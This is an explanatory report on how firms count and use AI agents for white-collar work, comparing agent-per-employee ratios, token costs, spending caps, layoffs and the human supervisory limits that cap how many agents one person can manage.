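# Replacing White-Collar Work with AI Agents: Numbers per Firm, Productivity, Jobs and the Pace of Adoption

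## What an AI agent is and how its use at work is measured

An AI agent is a computer system that takes a goal from a person, plans steps toward it and carries them out with tools such as files, program code or a web browser. It is built around a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Since early 2025, these two American companies and their competitors have sold agents, first to programmers and then to other office workers, who use them to write software, analyse data and draft documents. Employers and economists disagree about how much office work agents will take over and how soon, partly because two people who quote a number of "agents per employee" may have counted different things.

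### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot returns text and leaves the user to act on it, while an agent also does some of the work that follows. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and three universities, describe this as a move from consultation to delegation in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, their study of OpenAI's agent Codex. They acknowledge that the line is blurred, since ChatGPT can browse the web and run code, and some exchanges with Codex are ordinary conversation. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the work that follows it) used at least one outside tool, as did 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

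*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition, in which an agent consists of a model and a harness. The model chooses what to do. The harness is the software around the model that supplies it with information, carries out the actions it proposes and returns the results. The agent acts inside a workspace of files, applications and records, and a person or a program then checks the outcome against the task. This definition is broad enough to include a question-answering system, so long as someone delegates the answering to it and checks the answers. Most figures on agents at work cover a narrower class of systems, those that take several steps and use tools.

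Suppose a finance manager wants to know why the marketing department overspent in March. The manager gives the agent the question, tells it which folders it may open, and forbids it to alter the ledger. The harness passes all this to the model with a list of tools. The model plans to find the budget and the actual spending, compare them line by line, look for causes and write a memo. It then produces a tool call, a short structured instruction to open the budget spreadsheet. The harness opens the file and returns its contents, which the model reads before producing the next call. The task may take forty calls. The agent runs a small program to match invoices to budget lines, finds that one trade-fair invoice appears twice, and searches the department's email for an explanation. It checks the totals in its own table against the ledger, corrects a mistake, and returns a memo and a spreadsheet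 with a note that one payment remains unexplained. Everything from the request to the memo is one session, which is a continuous run of work by an agent on one thread of tasks.

The manager still has to decide whether the memo is right. Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. According to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, the agent gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new paper with little prompting. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit the result by hand. The agent had missed some of the data it needed and miscoded some of the rest. An outside check is therefore needed even when an agent has checked its own work, and any estimate of what the agent saves should include the time that check takes.

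### Jobs as bundles of tasks

White-collar work has no exact boundary, but the term usually means paid work with information rather than with the hands, such as administration, accounting, law, software, research, sales and management. Xu and colleagues limit themselves to "digital knowledge work", which they find in office productivity, professional services, enterprise operations, software engineering and scientific research. This is close to the usual meaning, but it covers only what people do on files and applications. It leaves out other parts of an accountant's or lawyer's job, such as sitting in meetings, negotiating and reassuring clients.

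For this reason economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may take over while others stay with the worker. Suppose five analysts each spend two days a week on reports like the one above. If agents did all the reports, and checking them took no time, three analysts' worth of work would remain. The firm might then employ three analysts. It might also keep all five and give them work that nobody had time for, or order many more reports now that each takes less work. The share of tasks that agents can do does not determine which of these happens. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to two earlier findings. Autor, Levy and Murnane showed in 2003 that computers replaced workers in some activities and complemented them in others, and Acemoglu and Restrepo showed in 2018 how new tasks can offset the loss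 of old ones. Agents already create new tasks for workers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's employees have turned to "meta-work", which means monitoring agents and building tools that make the agents' work visible.

Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that it helps a person who still does the task. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, writing for the US Federal Reserve, list both among the common predictions about AI and jobs, along with the creation of new occupations. The same use of AI can count as either, depending on whether one looks at the task or the person. In the finance example, the agent automated the memo and augmented the manager. Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has ‘Potential’ to Displace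 Workers*, cites an Anthropic study in which 77% of businesses were using Claude to automate work and only 12% used it as a collaborative or learning tool. But a business that automates a task has not necessarily cut a job, and it may have automated something that no employee was doing.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's or a firm's work that AI could do, or that people already do with it. Anthropic compares the two, using an estimate by Eloundou and colleagues of what language models could do and data on what its own users do. It combines tasks into occupations, weighted by the time each task takes, and occupations into groups, weighted by employment. In theory, models could do 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones. Observed use in the computer and mathematical group reached only 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's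 new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. The gap could mean that adoption is still at an early stage, or that the theoretical figure overstates what is practical. The data also leave out people who use other companies' models, which contributes to the gap. Borri and colleagues use "exposure" differently, to mean how closely a firm's share price moves with the weekly growth of agent use.

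### What each measure of adoption leaves out

The share of firms that use AI is the most familiar measure and perhaps the least stable. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms had adopted AI. In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms that had adopted it employed about 78% of the workforce. Both figures can be correct because firms with 250 or more employees, the heaviest adopters, make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of workers. Results also depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and it then widened the question to any business function. Reported adoption in manufacturing was 159% higher on the new question.

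A firm that says it uses AI agents may have one employee using them or a fully automated department. In a 2026 survey of firms by Genpact, a business-services company, 79% of respondents said they had agents in production, but only 20% said they used them broadly and consistently, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*.

Counting workers instead of firms avoids the problem of firm size, but it still doesn't account for how intensively people use AI. Allen's third survey, of individuals, put the share of the workforce using generative AI for work at about 41%. In a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, summarised in WICPA's *Rising AI adoption spurs workforce changes, new survey finds* (2026), half used AI at work at least a few times a year and 13% used it daily. These figures don't distinguish chatbots from agents. The difference is large in data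 that separate the two. Johnston and colleagues found that only 17.3% of the people using OpenAI's products through an organisation had used its agent Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 63.3% of that group's output.

They measured that output in tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and AI companies bill by it. Borri and colleagues obtained token records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's token consumption. To isolate agents, they counted "agentic tokens", those in responses that end with a call to an outside tool. By this count, agent use on the service rose from 1.8 trillion tokens in September 2025 to 371 trillion in September 2026, roughly a two-hundredfold increase. The work that agents did cannot have grown by the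 same factor. OpenRouter's total traffic grew more than twentyfold over the same year, so part of the rise reflects the growth of the service. Agents also use many tokens per request, because the model has to read files, tool results and its own earlier steps, and a badly organised agent raises the count further by rereading the same files. In a sample from the summer and autumn of 2026, the average coding request used about 61,000 tokens and the average agent request about 48,000, while requests of other kinds averaged about 9,500.

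Agent hours are the total time that agents spend running, including those that run in parallel. One person can therefore generate more than 24 agent hours in a day, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the company's heaviest users regularly pass 60. The total depends on which pauses are counted as running time. Johnston and colleagues include pauses of up to 30 minutes and exclude longer ones, which often mean that the agent is waiting for its user. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that such waiting causes 80% of the delays in sessions at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues write that interactive agents at Anthropic logged six hours for each employee hour. For a 40-hour week, that ratio gives 240 agent hours, which about one and a half agents could supply by running day and night, so it does not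 show that each employee had six agents running throughout the working day.

Concurrency, the number of agents working for one person at the same moment, comes closer to that picture, but it also depends on how it is defined. Johnston and colleagues count turns in separate threads that overlap by more than 30 seconds, and take each user's peak over a week. By this measure, about a third of users outside OpenAI ever had two agents running at once. Axios, citing another OpenAI report, says more than 60% of users ran several tasks at some point in the day. The daily figure should be the lower one, because a day is a shorter window than a week. Neither source explains the discrepancy, but it would arise if the higher figure included tasks that were open and idle.

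Spending has one advantage over all of these measures, because it shows that somebody judged the use worth paying for. But it also depends on price. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) plots the dollars that users paid per million agentic tokens beside the number of tokens. The two need separate axes because spending stays flat if the price halves while use doubles. Spending also misses use that costs nothing extra, such as use under a flat subscription or inside OpenAI, where staff face no limits on quantity.

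### One firm, three answers

A firm's number of agents can vary widely depending on what is counted. In a hypothetical firm of 100 people, staff have configured 300 agents over the past year, each with a name and standing instructions, such as one that checks expense claims and one that summarises contracts. Many of them are unused. Forty employees work with agents regularly, and each opens three sessions a day, which makes 40 × 3 × 20 = 2,400 sessions in a month of 20 working days. The agent runs for 20 minutes in an average session, so the month's total is 800 agent hours. The office is open for 160 hours in the month, so an average of 800 ÷ 160 = 5 agents are running at once.

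| Measure | Count | Agents per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Agents configured | 300 | 3 |
| Sessions opened in a month | 2,400 | 24 |
| Agents running at once, average in office hours | 5 | 0.05 |

The highest figure is 480 times the lowest, although all the rows describe the same firm. Depending on the row used, the firm has three agents for every employee or one for every twenty employees. The last row is calculated using Little's law, a general rule of queueing theory. Under this law, the average number of jobs in progress equals the rate at which they start multiplied by the average time each one lasts. Here 15 sessions start in each office hour and each lasts a third of an hour, so an average of five are in progress at once.

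Each of the three counts can also change independently of the others. If the agents take on longer assignments and run for 40 minutes, ten will be running at once, but the number of configured agents and the number of sessions will not change. If the firm deletes 200 agents that nobody uses, the number of configured agents falls by two thirds and no work stops. If each agent splits its job among several helper agents, the number running rises again, though the finished work may be the same.

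### From coding tools to office agents

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a command-line tool, which users operate by typing instructions into a text window. OpenAI made a limited release of Codex in April. Both tools were for programmers. Borri and colleagues treat the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025 as the point at which agents became markedly more capable. The agentic share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September, then rose every month to reach 76.8% a year later.

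Products for other office workers came soon after. Anthropic released a web version of its agent in October 2025, and both companies released desktop applications in 2026. Anthropic began selling Claude Cowork to businesses some months before OpenAI released its rival product, ChatGPT Work (Geo News, *OpenAI unveils AI agent to complete work tasks across apps*, 2026). ChatGPT Work came out on 9 July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, deepening race for workplace AI tools*, 2026). It gathers material from a user's applications and files, breaks a job into smaller steps and produces documents, spreadsheets and presentations (McNeal, *OpenAI launches an AI agent built to automate your entire job*, 2026). By October, Google's cloud business had an agent for work across Gmail, Docs, Sheets and Calendar (Digital Matters, *What Is Gemini Agent?*, 2026).

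The evidence on AI agents at work is limited by when it was collected. Surveys from 2025 mostly measured chatbot use, and the longest records of agent use come from software development, where results are unusually easy to test.

Three questions are in dispute: how many agents a firm runs, or could run, for each employee; how productive the agents are once someone has checked and corrected their work; and what happens to jobs. The answer to the first depends on the counting method and on how many agents a person can supervise. On jobs, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presents the need for humans as either a bottleneck that will slow productivity gains or a "force multiplier" that will keep people employed. It could well be both, since a step that only people can do limits output and also gives a firm a reason to keep paying them.

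## How many agents companies say they run

The best-known count of agents at a single company comes from McKinsey, a management consultancy with about 40,000 employees. In January 2026 its head, Bob Sternfels, said the firm had about 20,000 agents, on the HBR IdeaCast podcast episode *Where McKinsey—and Consulting—Go From Here* (2026). It had only 3,000 a year and a half earlier, according to *McKinsey challenges graduates to master AI tools* (Angelo, 2026). Also in January, at a trade show in Las Vegas, Sternfels raised the figure to about 25,000, which a company representative later confirmed. That appears to be McKinsey's latest public count.

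IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that Sternfels expected the firm to have as many agents as people before the end of 2026. On the podcast, he said that in another 18 months "every employee will be enabled by one or more agents". That goal is looser, because a single agent shared by all 40,000 employees would meet it.

### Agents that staff have set up

McKinsey has not explained what it counts as an agent. The figure probably covers agents that someone has configured rather than those running at a given moment, since that number would change from minute to minute. Many seem to do narrow jobs. When the count stood at 12,000, the most widely used agent helped write documents in the firm's house style, and others summarised documents and interviews, according to Briefly's *McKinsey Terrified as It Realizes AI Can Do Its Job Perfectly*, a digest of another outlet's article.

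McKinsey's output figures also suggest that an agent does much less work than an employee. IBTimes UK reports that AI saved the firm 1.5 million hours of searching and synthesis in one year. Spread over 40,000 employees, that is 37.5 hours each, or about one working week. If each of the 25,000 agents did as much as a person working 1,800 hours a year, they would supply 45 million hours, thirty times the reported saving. The comparison is rough, because the saving covers only one kind of work and the firm had fewer agents for much of that year, but those two factors would have to explain a thirtyfold difference.

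ClickUp, which makes project management software, has disclosed more about its agents. *Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that it had around 3,000 agents and 1,300 employees in May 2026, and calls this roughly three to one, though the ratio is about 2.3 to one. An internal chart lists each agent's name, the employee responsible for it and its running cost. The chief executive, Zeb Evans, has an agent that reads his email, chat and project dashboards and sends him a digest laid out like a newspaper. Another stands in for him, and employees must work through a question with it before asking him.

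A third agent, Wall-E, coordinates speakers and schedules for online seminars. Arianna Young, the marketer who created it, says it allowed her to hold six seminars a month instead of one. It once sent her colleagues urgent alerts about confirming a moderator because she had told it that doing so was important. ClickUp's agents cannot delete anything or put code into the live product.

These are also configured agents, and some of them rarely run. While showing Lazzaro the chart, Evans found one that cost $9 per run, which didn't worry him much because it ran so rarely. It counts as one of the 3,000 agents, the same as one that runs all day.

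High agent counts help ClickUp and McKinsey advertise what they sell, though the counts may still be accurate. ClickUp offers customers the agent technology it uses internally. McKinsey sells a product suite called "agents at scale", and advising on AI brings in 40% of its revenue, according to Briefly.

### Agents launched for a single task

Techaisle's *144 AI Agents Per Human Employee* reports much higher figures, with 144 agents per employee in midmarket companies, those between small businesses and large corporations, and 59 in small businesses. Techaisle is a market-research firm, and its article advises technology vendors and resellers on where their revenue will come from. The article gives no sample size, and its figures cover only firms that have built their own agent systems, which Techaisle calls the leading edge. Such firms are probably a minority, since in *The state of AI in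 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) only 22% of respondents from organisations with revenues of $1 billion or less reported scaling agents.

Techaisle says most of the agents it counts are short-lived. For example, when a business signs up a new customer, one agent verifies the company, another provides the software licences, a third looks up the risk that the customer will leave, a fourth assembles welcome materials and a fifth updates the ledger. Each shuts down once its task is complete, but Techaisle counts all five. The 144 is therefore a running total of launches over "a typical operating period" of unstated length.

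The number of agents running at once depends on the length of that period. If each agent runs for two minutes, 144 of them run for 4.8 hours in total. Over an eight-hour day, that is an average of 0.6 agents running per employee at any moment. Over a month of 160 working hours, it is 0.03. Both averages are consistent with the published figure, and both are far below 144 agents working at once for each employee.

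### Forecasts for 2029 and 2036

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the most quoted forecast at a press session in March 2026. He said that in ten years the company would "hopefully" have 75,000 employees, who "will be working with 7.5 million agents", or 100 agents each. Nvidia had 42,000 employees at the time, according to Fortune (2026), so he was also forecasting more human staff.

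Huang seems to have meant agents that are actually running. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia workforce to be dominated by AI agents in a decade* (2026) quotes him as saying the agents would work around the clock. A hundred agents running all day would add up to 2,400 agent hours a day per employee, about 40 times the 60 hours that OpenAI's heaviest users now regularly exceed. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, so it would profit from this use.

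IDC (2025), a market-research company, forecast in December 2025 that the world would have more than 1 billion actively deployed agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. This implies about 25 million in 2025. The total includes agents built into other companies' applications and those that firms configure or build for themselves. Four months earlier, IDC had forecast a tenfold rise over five years in the number and complexity of third-party and custom-built agents. The two forecasts differ in scope, so the larger multiple does not necessarily mean that IDC raised its estimate.

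IDC also forecast that the billion agents would take 217 billion actions and use 3.7 trillion tokens a day. *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026), a set of slides for IDC from the following April, repeats these numbers. They come to 217 actions and 3,700 tokens per agent per day. The average agent request on OpenRouter, the service whose records Borri and colleagues analysed, used about 48,000 tokens, which is almost two weeks' use for the average agent in IDC's forecast.

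IDC's forecast for total use already looks too low. OpenRouter, which handles a small share of the world's tokens, processed about 12 trillion agentic tokens a day in September 2026. Unless IDC counts tokens much more narrowly, this one service passed IDC's worldwide figure for 2029 three years early. The forecast of a billion agents may still prove right, but that would be hard to confirm because there is no agreed way to count agents.

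### The ratios side by side

| Firm or group | What the figure counts | Agents per employee | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY, tax | Specialised agents shared by 80,000 professionals | 0.002 | Enterprise DNA |
| McKinsey, January 2026 | Undefined, probably configured agents | 0.6 | IBTimes UK |
| ClickUp, May 2026 | Named agents with owners | 2.3 | Lazzaro |
| Small businesses at the leading edge | Launches over an unstated period | 59 | Techaisle |
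| Nvidia, forecast for 2036 | Agents working around the clock | 100 | Fortune |
| Midmarket firms at the leading edge | Launches over an unstated period | 144 | Techaisle |

Techaisle's midmarket ratio is about 230 times McKinsey's. The gap probably comes from different counting methods, since the wording of the two claims suggests that McKinsey counts each agent once, however often it runs, while Techaisle counts each launch. Mid-sized companies are unlikely to be 230 times further along than a consultancy that sells agent systems.

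The gap between McKinsey and EY, an accounting and consulting firm, is even larger. EY has 150 tax agents supporting 80,000 professionals, according to Enterprise DNA, so McKinsey's ratio is more than 300 times EY's. EY counts an agent once even if thousands of people use it. If it gave every professional a personal copy of all 150, it would have 12 million agents doing the same tax work, and its ratio would rise from 0.002 to 150, slightly above Techaisle's.

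The basic weakness of agents per employee as a statistic is that an agent doesn't represent a standard amount of work. It may sit unused for a year, or it may run all day in a thousand copies. Headcount is more informative because people have limited hours, so 100 full-time employees supply roughly twice as much labour as 50.

Surveys of executives produce lower numbers. Gravitee, which sells software for governing agents, surveyed 250 senior executives at British companies with at least 250 employees. Startups Magazine's *100K AI workers to enter the workforce by 2026* reports that most of the companies expected to have between 16 and 20 agents, which is at most 0.08 per employee. These executives may have been thinking of a few large systems, such as one that handles customer complaints, rather than every assistant an employee might set up.

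### Headcount and output

As McKinsey added agents, its client-facing roles grew by a quarter and its support roles shrank by a quarter, IBTimes UK reports, while the "productivity" of the support functions rose by 10%. That 10% could refer to total output or to output per person. If total output rose by 10% with 25% fewer people, output per person rose by 47%. If output per person rose by 10%, total output fell by 17.5%. Sternfels presents the change as growth without extra headcount, which fits the first reading better.

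Agents are only one possible cause of McKinsey's shrinking headcount. The firm had already gone from more than 45,000 employees at the end of 2023 to about 40,000 by June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and it had only about 3,000 agents midway through that period. Bloomberg's *McKinsey Cuts About 200 Tech Jobs, Shifts More Roles to AI* (2025) reported that the firm cut those jobs in November 2025 while using AI to automate some positions. A month later, Bloomberg's *McKinsey Bosses Plot Thousands of Job Cuts With Fees Under Fire* (2025) reported that the firm's leaders were discussing cuts of about 10% in departments that do not serve clients. The headline mentions pressure on fees, which would be a reason to cut costs with or without agents.

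ClickUp cut jobs within days of Lazzaro's article. *ClickUp Cuts 22% of Its Workforce* (Carey, 2026) reports that the company laid off about 286 of its 1,300 employees. That left about 1,014 people working with the same 3,000 agents, which is almost exactly the three agents per employee that ClickUp had advertised.

*ClickUp Cuts 22% of Staff as CEO Pushes AI-First ‘100x Org’ Model* (Jungco, 2026) reports that Evans presented the layoffs as part of an AI restructuring. He denied that the aim was to cut costs and offered salaries of up to $1 million to employees whose work with AI has "100x impact". According to IANS's *US software firm ClickUp sacks 22 pc of workforce, CEO ‘owns’ layoffs*, he also rejected the idea that AI makes everyone more productive, arguing that many existing workflows create bottlenecks if left unchanged. There is little evidence on the company's output. The main figure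 in Lazzaro's account is Young's six seminars a month, which measures activity, not sales.

Two months later Monday.com, another maker of project-management software, began laying off about 620 people, or 20% of its workforce. Its co-chief executive, Eran Zinman, wrote that the company did not make the decision to reduce costs or replace people with AI (Kovar, 2026, *‘Painful Decision’*). The two companies made cuts of similar size but explained them differently. Both have reasons to choose their words carefully, since they sell AI products to employers and also have to keep their remaining staff, so an employer's explanation of a layoff is weak evidence of what agents did.

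### How much the counts are worth

The counts suggest that firms are using more agents. McKinsey's rose from 3,000 to 25,000 in about a year and a half, and although the firm may have loosened its definition, it would have needed a much looser one to account for the whole increase. Firms that use agents are also making or planning significant changes to their business. McKinsey has reportedly begun to test some job candidates on how well they work with Lilli, its in-house AI tool, and Sternfels says the firm is moving towards fees that depend on results, Angelo reports. In Gravitee's survey, 65% of firms planned to reduce headcount by the end of 2026, while nearly a quarter planned to increase it to support their use of agents.

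Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60% and replacing their work with AI, but cancelled the second wave of layoffs when its agents underdelivered (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*). A count of Meta's agents before the cancellation would have shown what the company intended, but not whether the agents could do the work.

No outside auditor has checked the published counts, and companies have little reason to remove agents they no longer use. Kate Smaje, McKinsey's global leader of technology and AI, uses the word "abandonware" in *Your AI agents need performance management, too* for forgotten tools that remain on a company's network but should no longer exist. She says that few organisations can recall making their agents' performance a priority. Her colleague Brooke Weddle describes a bias towards thinking that any agent is a good thing.

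That bias could get worse if managers adopt the ratio as a target. Microsoft, which sells agents to businesses, proposes a "human-agent ratio" as a new metric, though it expects the best value to vary by task, process and industry. Its example is a data scientist with three agents, one to search for new research, one to help with statistics and one to draft briefs. Splitting the research agent into ten would raise the count from three to twelve without improving the work.

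### What a usable count would report

To report a meaningful agent count, a company would first have to define an agent, including whether a saved set of instructions qualifies and whether helpers launched by another agent count separately. It could then report how many agents had run at least once in the past month, and how many were running at once in an average working hour. Anthropic's six agent hours per employee hour is closer to this than any of the ratios above, because it measures running time. A company reporting a ratio would also have to say which employees it included, since EY's figure covers one group of professionals and McKinsey's covers the whole firm.

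Even the number of agents running doesn't measure how good their work was. To show that, a company would have to report how many tasks its agents finished, what share of the results people accepted, and how long people spent directing, checking and correcting the agents. It should also report what the agents cost. McKinsey describes firms asking "Which of my 47 agents are worth it, and how would I know?" ClickUp's chart lists an owner and a cost per run for each agent. To judge the one that costs $9, Evans would also need to know how often its results were used and what the same work would have cost without it.

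## What limits the number of agents per worker

A firm can configure agents at almost no cost, but it has to pay to run them, and someone has to instruct them and check their work. The number of agents one employee can use therefore depends on the price of an agent hour and how much attention each agent takes.

### The cost of an agent hour

An agent's hourly cost is the number of tokens it uses in an hour multiplied by the price per token. Most of those tokens are text that the model rereads at every step, and the provider charges less for the parts it has cached. In August 2026, Anthropic's list prices for its model Fable 5 were $10 per million tokens of input, $50 per million of output and $1 per million of cached text reread (Migdal, 2026, *Claude Code pricing*). Opus 5 cost half as much.

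Migdal also calculated that one coding project, spread over 24 hours in July, cost $180.91 at list prices. The main agent used Fable 5 and was active in 19 quarter-hours, or 4.75 hours. It used 88 million tokens for $131, including about 86 million reread tokens for $86. That is 18.5 million tokens an hour at an average of $1.50 per million, or about $28 an hour. Up to five helper agents at a time, using Opus 5, cost another $50. If each helper ran for the whole of every quarter-hour in which it was active, the helpers ran for a total of 8.75 hours at $5.70 an hour, and the average across all the agents was about $13.40 an hour.

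Most users spend less. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code costs businesses an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. Anthropic's economic research found that people who use the tool use it for an average of 20 hours a week. Over a five-day week, that is four hours a day, or about $3.25 an hour. This figure is rough because the two averages cover different groups of people, and the time a person uses the tool is not the same as the time the agent runs.

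Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimates an hour of a software engineer's work at $50 to $100. The table uses the midpoint, $75.

| Case | Cost per agent hour | Share of an engineer's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Average Claude Code user | $3.25 | 4% |
| Migdal's helper agents | $5.70 | 8% |
| Migdal's project, all agents | $13.40 | 18% |
| Migdal's main agent | $28 | 37% |

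Costs are also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money* examined eight models on a standard set of coding tasks and found that runs of the same task could differ thirtyfold in token use.

An agent hour is cheaper than an engineer's hour in every row, but the two don't produce the same amount of work. At $13.40, an agent hour pays for itself if it saves the engineer 11 minutes. If the engineer spends 15 minutes on instructions and checking, then to break even the agent has to do work that would have taken the engineer 26 minutes.

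Individuals and small firms can pay far less than these prices with a subscription. Migdal's $200 plan covered usage in July that would have cost $2,986 at list prices, and another firm got about $8,000 of usage from the same plan in a test. But Anthropic limits its team subscription to 150 people. Larger companies have to buy its enterprise plan, which charges $20 per person and then bills every token at list price, so they pay the most per agent hour.

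### Bills and caps in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that cost had become a "huge issue" for customers, who had never raised it the year before, according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*. Fortune's *AI’s free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months. Uber then limited employees to $1,500 a month on each AI tool, though they can ask for more. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to link figures on AI use to more useful features for customers. Walmart limited use of its in-house agent. Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of cost. Some of its engineers had been spending $500 to $2,000 a month on the tool, according to The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’*.

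Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reports a consultant's claim that a client spent half a billion dollars in one month after setting no limits on Claude. At $13.40 an hour, that would pay for 37 million agent hours, or about 230,000 agents running for a full 160-hour working month. Only a very large company could spend that much, and the story relies on one consultant's account of an unnamed client.

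Some of the money spent on tokens bought very little. At Meta, an employee built a dashboard that ranked the 250 heaviest users of AI, and people competed for places on it by having agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Amazon dropped a similar ranking after employees gamed it. 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here* describes leaked audio in which staff at the consultancy Accenture discuss how to stop non-technical workers from using tokens on jobs such as turning PDFs into slides.

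Huang and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis talked with more than 50 companies and found that most had set a hard cap on AI spending per employee. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, a pharmaceutical company $500, and Workday and Stripe about $2,000. A cybersecurity company used softer limits of $800 for junior staff and $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff, and managers talked to anyone who went over. At many of these companies, most employees spent far less than the cap. Huang and colleagues consider the headlines about Uber and Meta overblown and expect spending to keep growing. Their firm sells estimates of AI companies' revenue, but data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, supports their view. The median Ramp customer spent $136 per employee per year on AI, the 90th percentile about $7,300 and the 99th almost $90,000.

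A monthly spending cap limits how many agents a worker can run. Uber's $1,500 cap pays for 112 agent hours at $13.40 an hour, or 0.7 of an agent running throughout the working month. At $3.25 an hour, it pays for 2.9 agents. The aerospace manufacturer's $250 cap pays for between 0.1 and 0.5 of an agent, and some of its heaviest users spent it all in four days.

These bills may also lead firms to cut jobs. Anuj Kapur, chief executive of the software company CloudBees, told Axios that workforce cuts may be "the only lever they can pull" to offset the cost of AI. If so, firms are making some of the layoffs they attribute to AI in order to pay for the tools, whether or not the tools have replaced anyone.

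### How many agents one person can keep busy

Robotics researchers were studying divided attention twenty years ago. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can control at once. They calculated it by dividing the time a robot works usefully after a command by the time the person has to spend on that robot.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, wrote the formula in terms of neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to put it right. While one robot works alone, the person has time to deal with NT/IT others, so

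fan-out = NT/IT + 1,

where the 1 is the original robot. The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it. An office agent usually stops while its user reads the result, so NT/IT gives the number actually running and the 1 is the agent that has the user's attention.

Suppose an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of a person's time. The fan-out, or the number of agents one person can handle, is 20/5 + 1 = 5. The person spends five minutes on each agent in turn and finishes with the fifth at minute 25, just as the first completes its 20 minutes alone. This schedule keeps the person busy the whole time without making any agent wait.

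With ten agents, a full round takes 50 minutes. The first agent is ready at minute 25 but waits until minute 50. Each agent runs for 20 minutes in every 50, so the average number running is 10 × 20/50 = 4, the same as with five agents, and the other five add no output. In general, once the number of agents N exceeds the fan-out, each one waits for N × IT − (NT + IT) minutes per cycle.

Real tasks are less regular, so the table also gives results for a standard queueing model in which the times vary randomly (with an exponential distribution) around the same averages of 20 and five minutes.

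| Agents | Wait per cycle, regular times | Wait per cycle, random times | Agents running, regular times | Agents running, random times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 min | 2 min | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 min | 6 min | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 25 min | 25 min | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 75 min | 75 min | 4.0 | 4.0 |

When times vary randomly, five agents sometimes finish together and queue for the person, and at other times they are all running and the person has nothing to do. A few spare agents therefore raise output slightly, but the average number running at once can't exceed four, however many agents there are.

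Even this assumes that interaction time stays the same as agents are added. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: deciding which robot needs help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer with more robots. If ten agents raise the interaction time from five minutes to seven, the average number running falls to 20/7, or 2.9, and the person would have done better with five agents. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective working below their maximum capacity.

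Olsen and Wood tested their formula by having people race for cash prizes to find targets in computer-generated mazes, each with 18 simulated robots. People kept an average of 1.5 robots active when the robots stopped at any obstacle, 5.1 when the robots planned routes around obstacles, and 9.1 when the mazes also had fewer obstacles. A person could therefore manage about six times as many robots when the robots were more capable and the task was easier, which suggests that no single fan-out will hold for all office work.

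Olsen and Wood's first measurements of neglect time were too high because they recorded how long a robot could keep going by itself. But people stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead, and they set short goals because they did not trust the robot with longer ones. For the same reasons, the longest run an AI agent can complete overstates its neglect time. Olsen and Wood also found that tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, because the robots hit obstacles sooner. If a faster model did the 20-minute job in ten minutes, fan-out would fall from five to three, but the person would still get 12 finished jobs an hour. So a firm may have fewer agents per employee because its agents are faster.

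*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, which applies the formula to drones, notes that it gives an upper bound for robots that are alike and independent. Office agents often are not independent, for example when two of them edit the same spreadsheet. Neglect time also depends on the standard of work the user will accept, so the same agent has a lower fan-out on a tax return than on a first draft.

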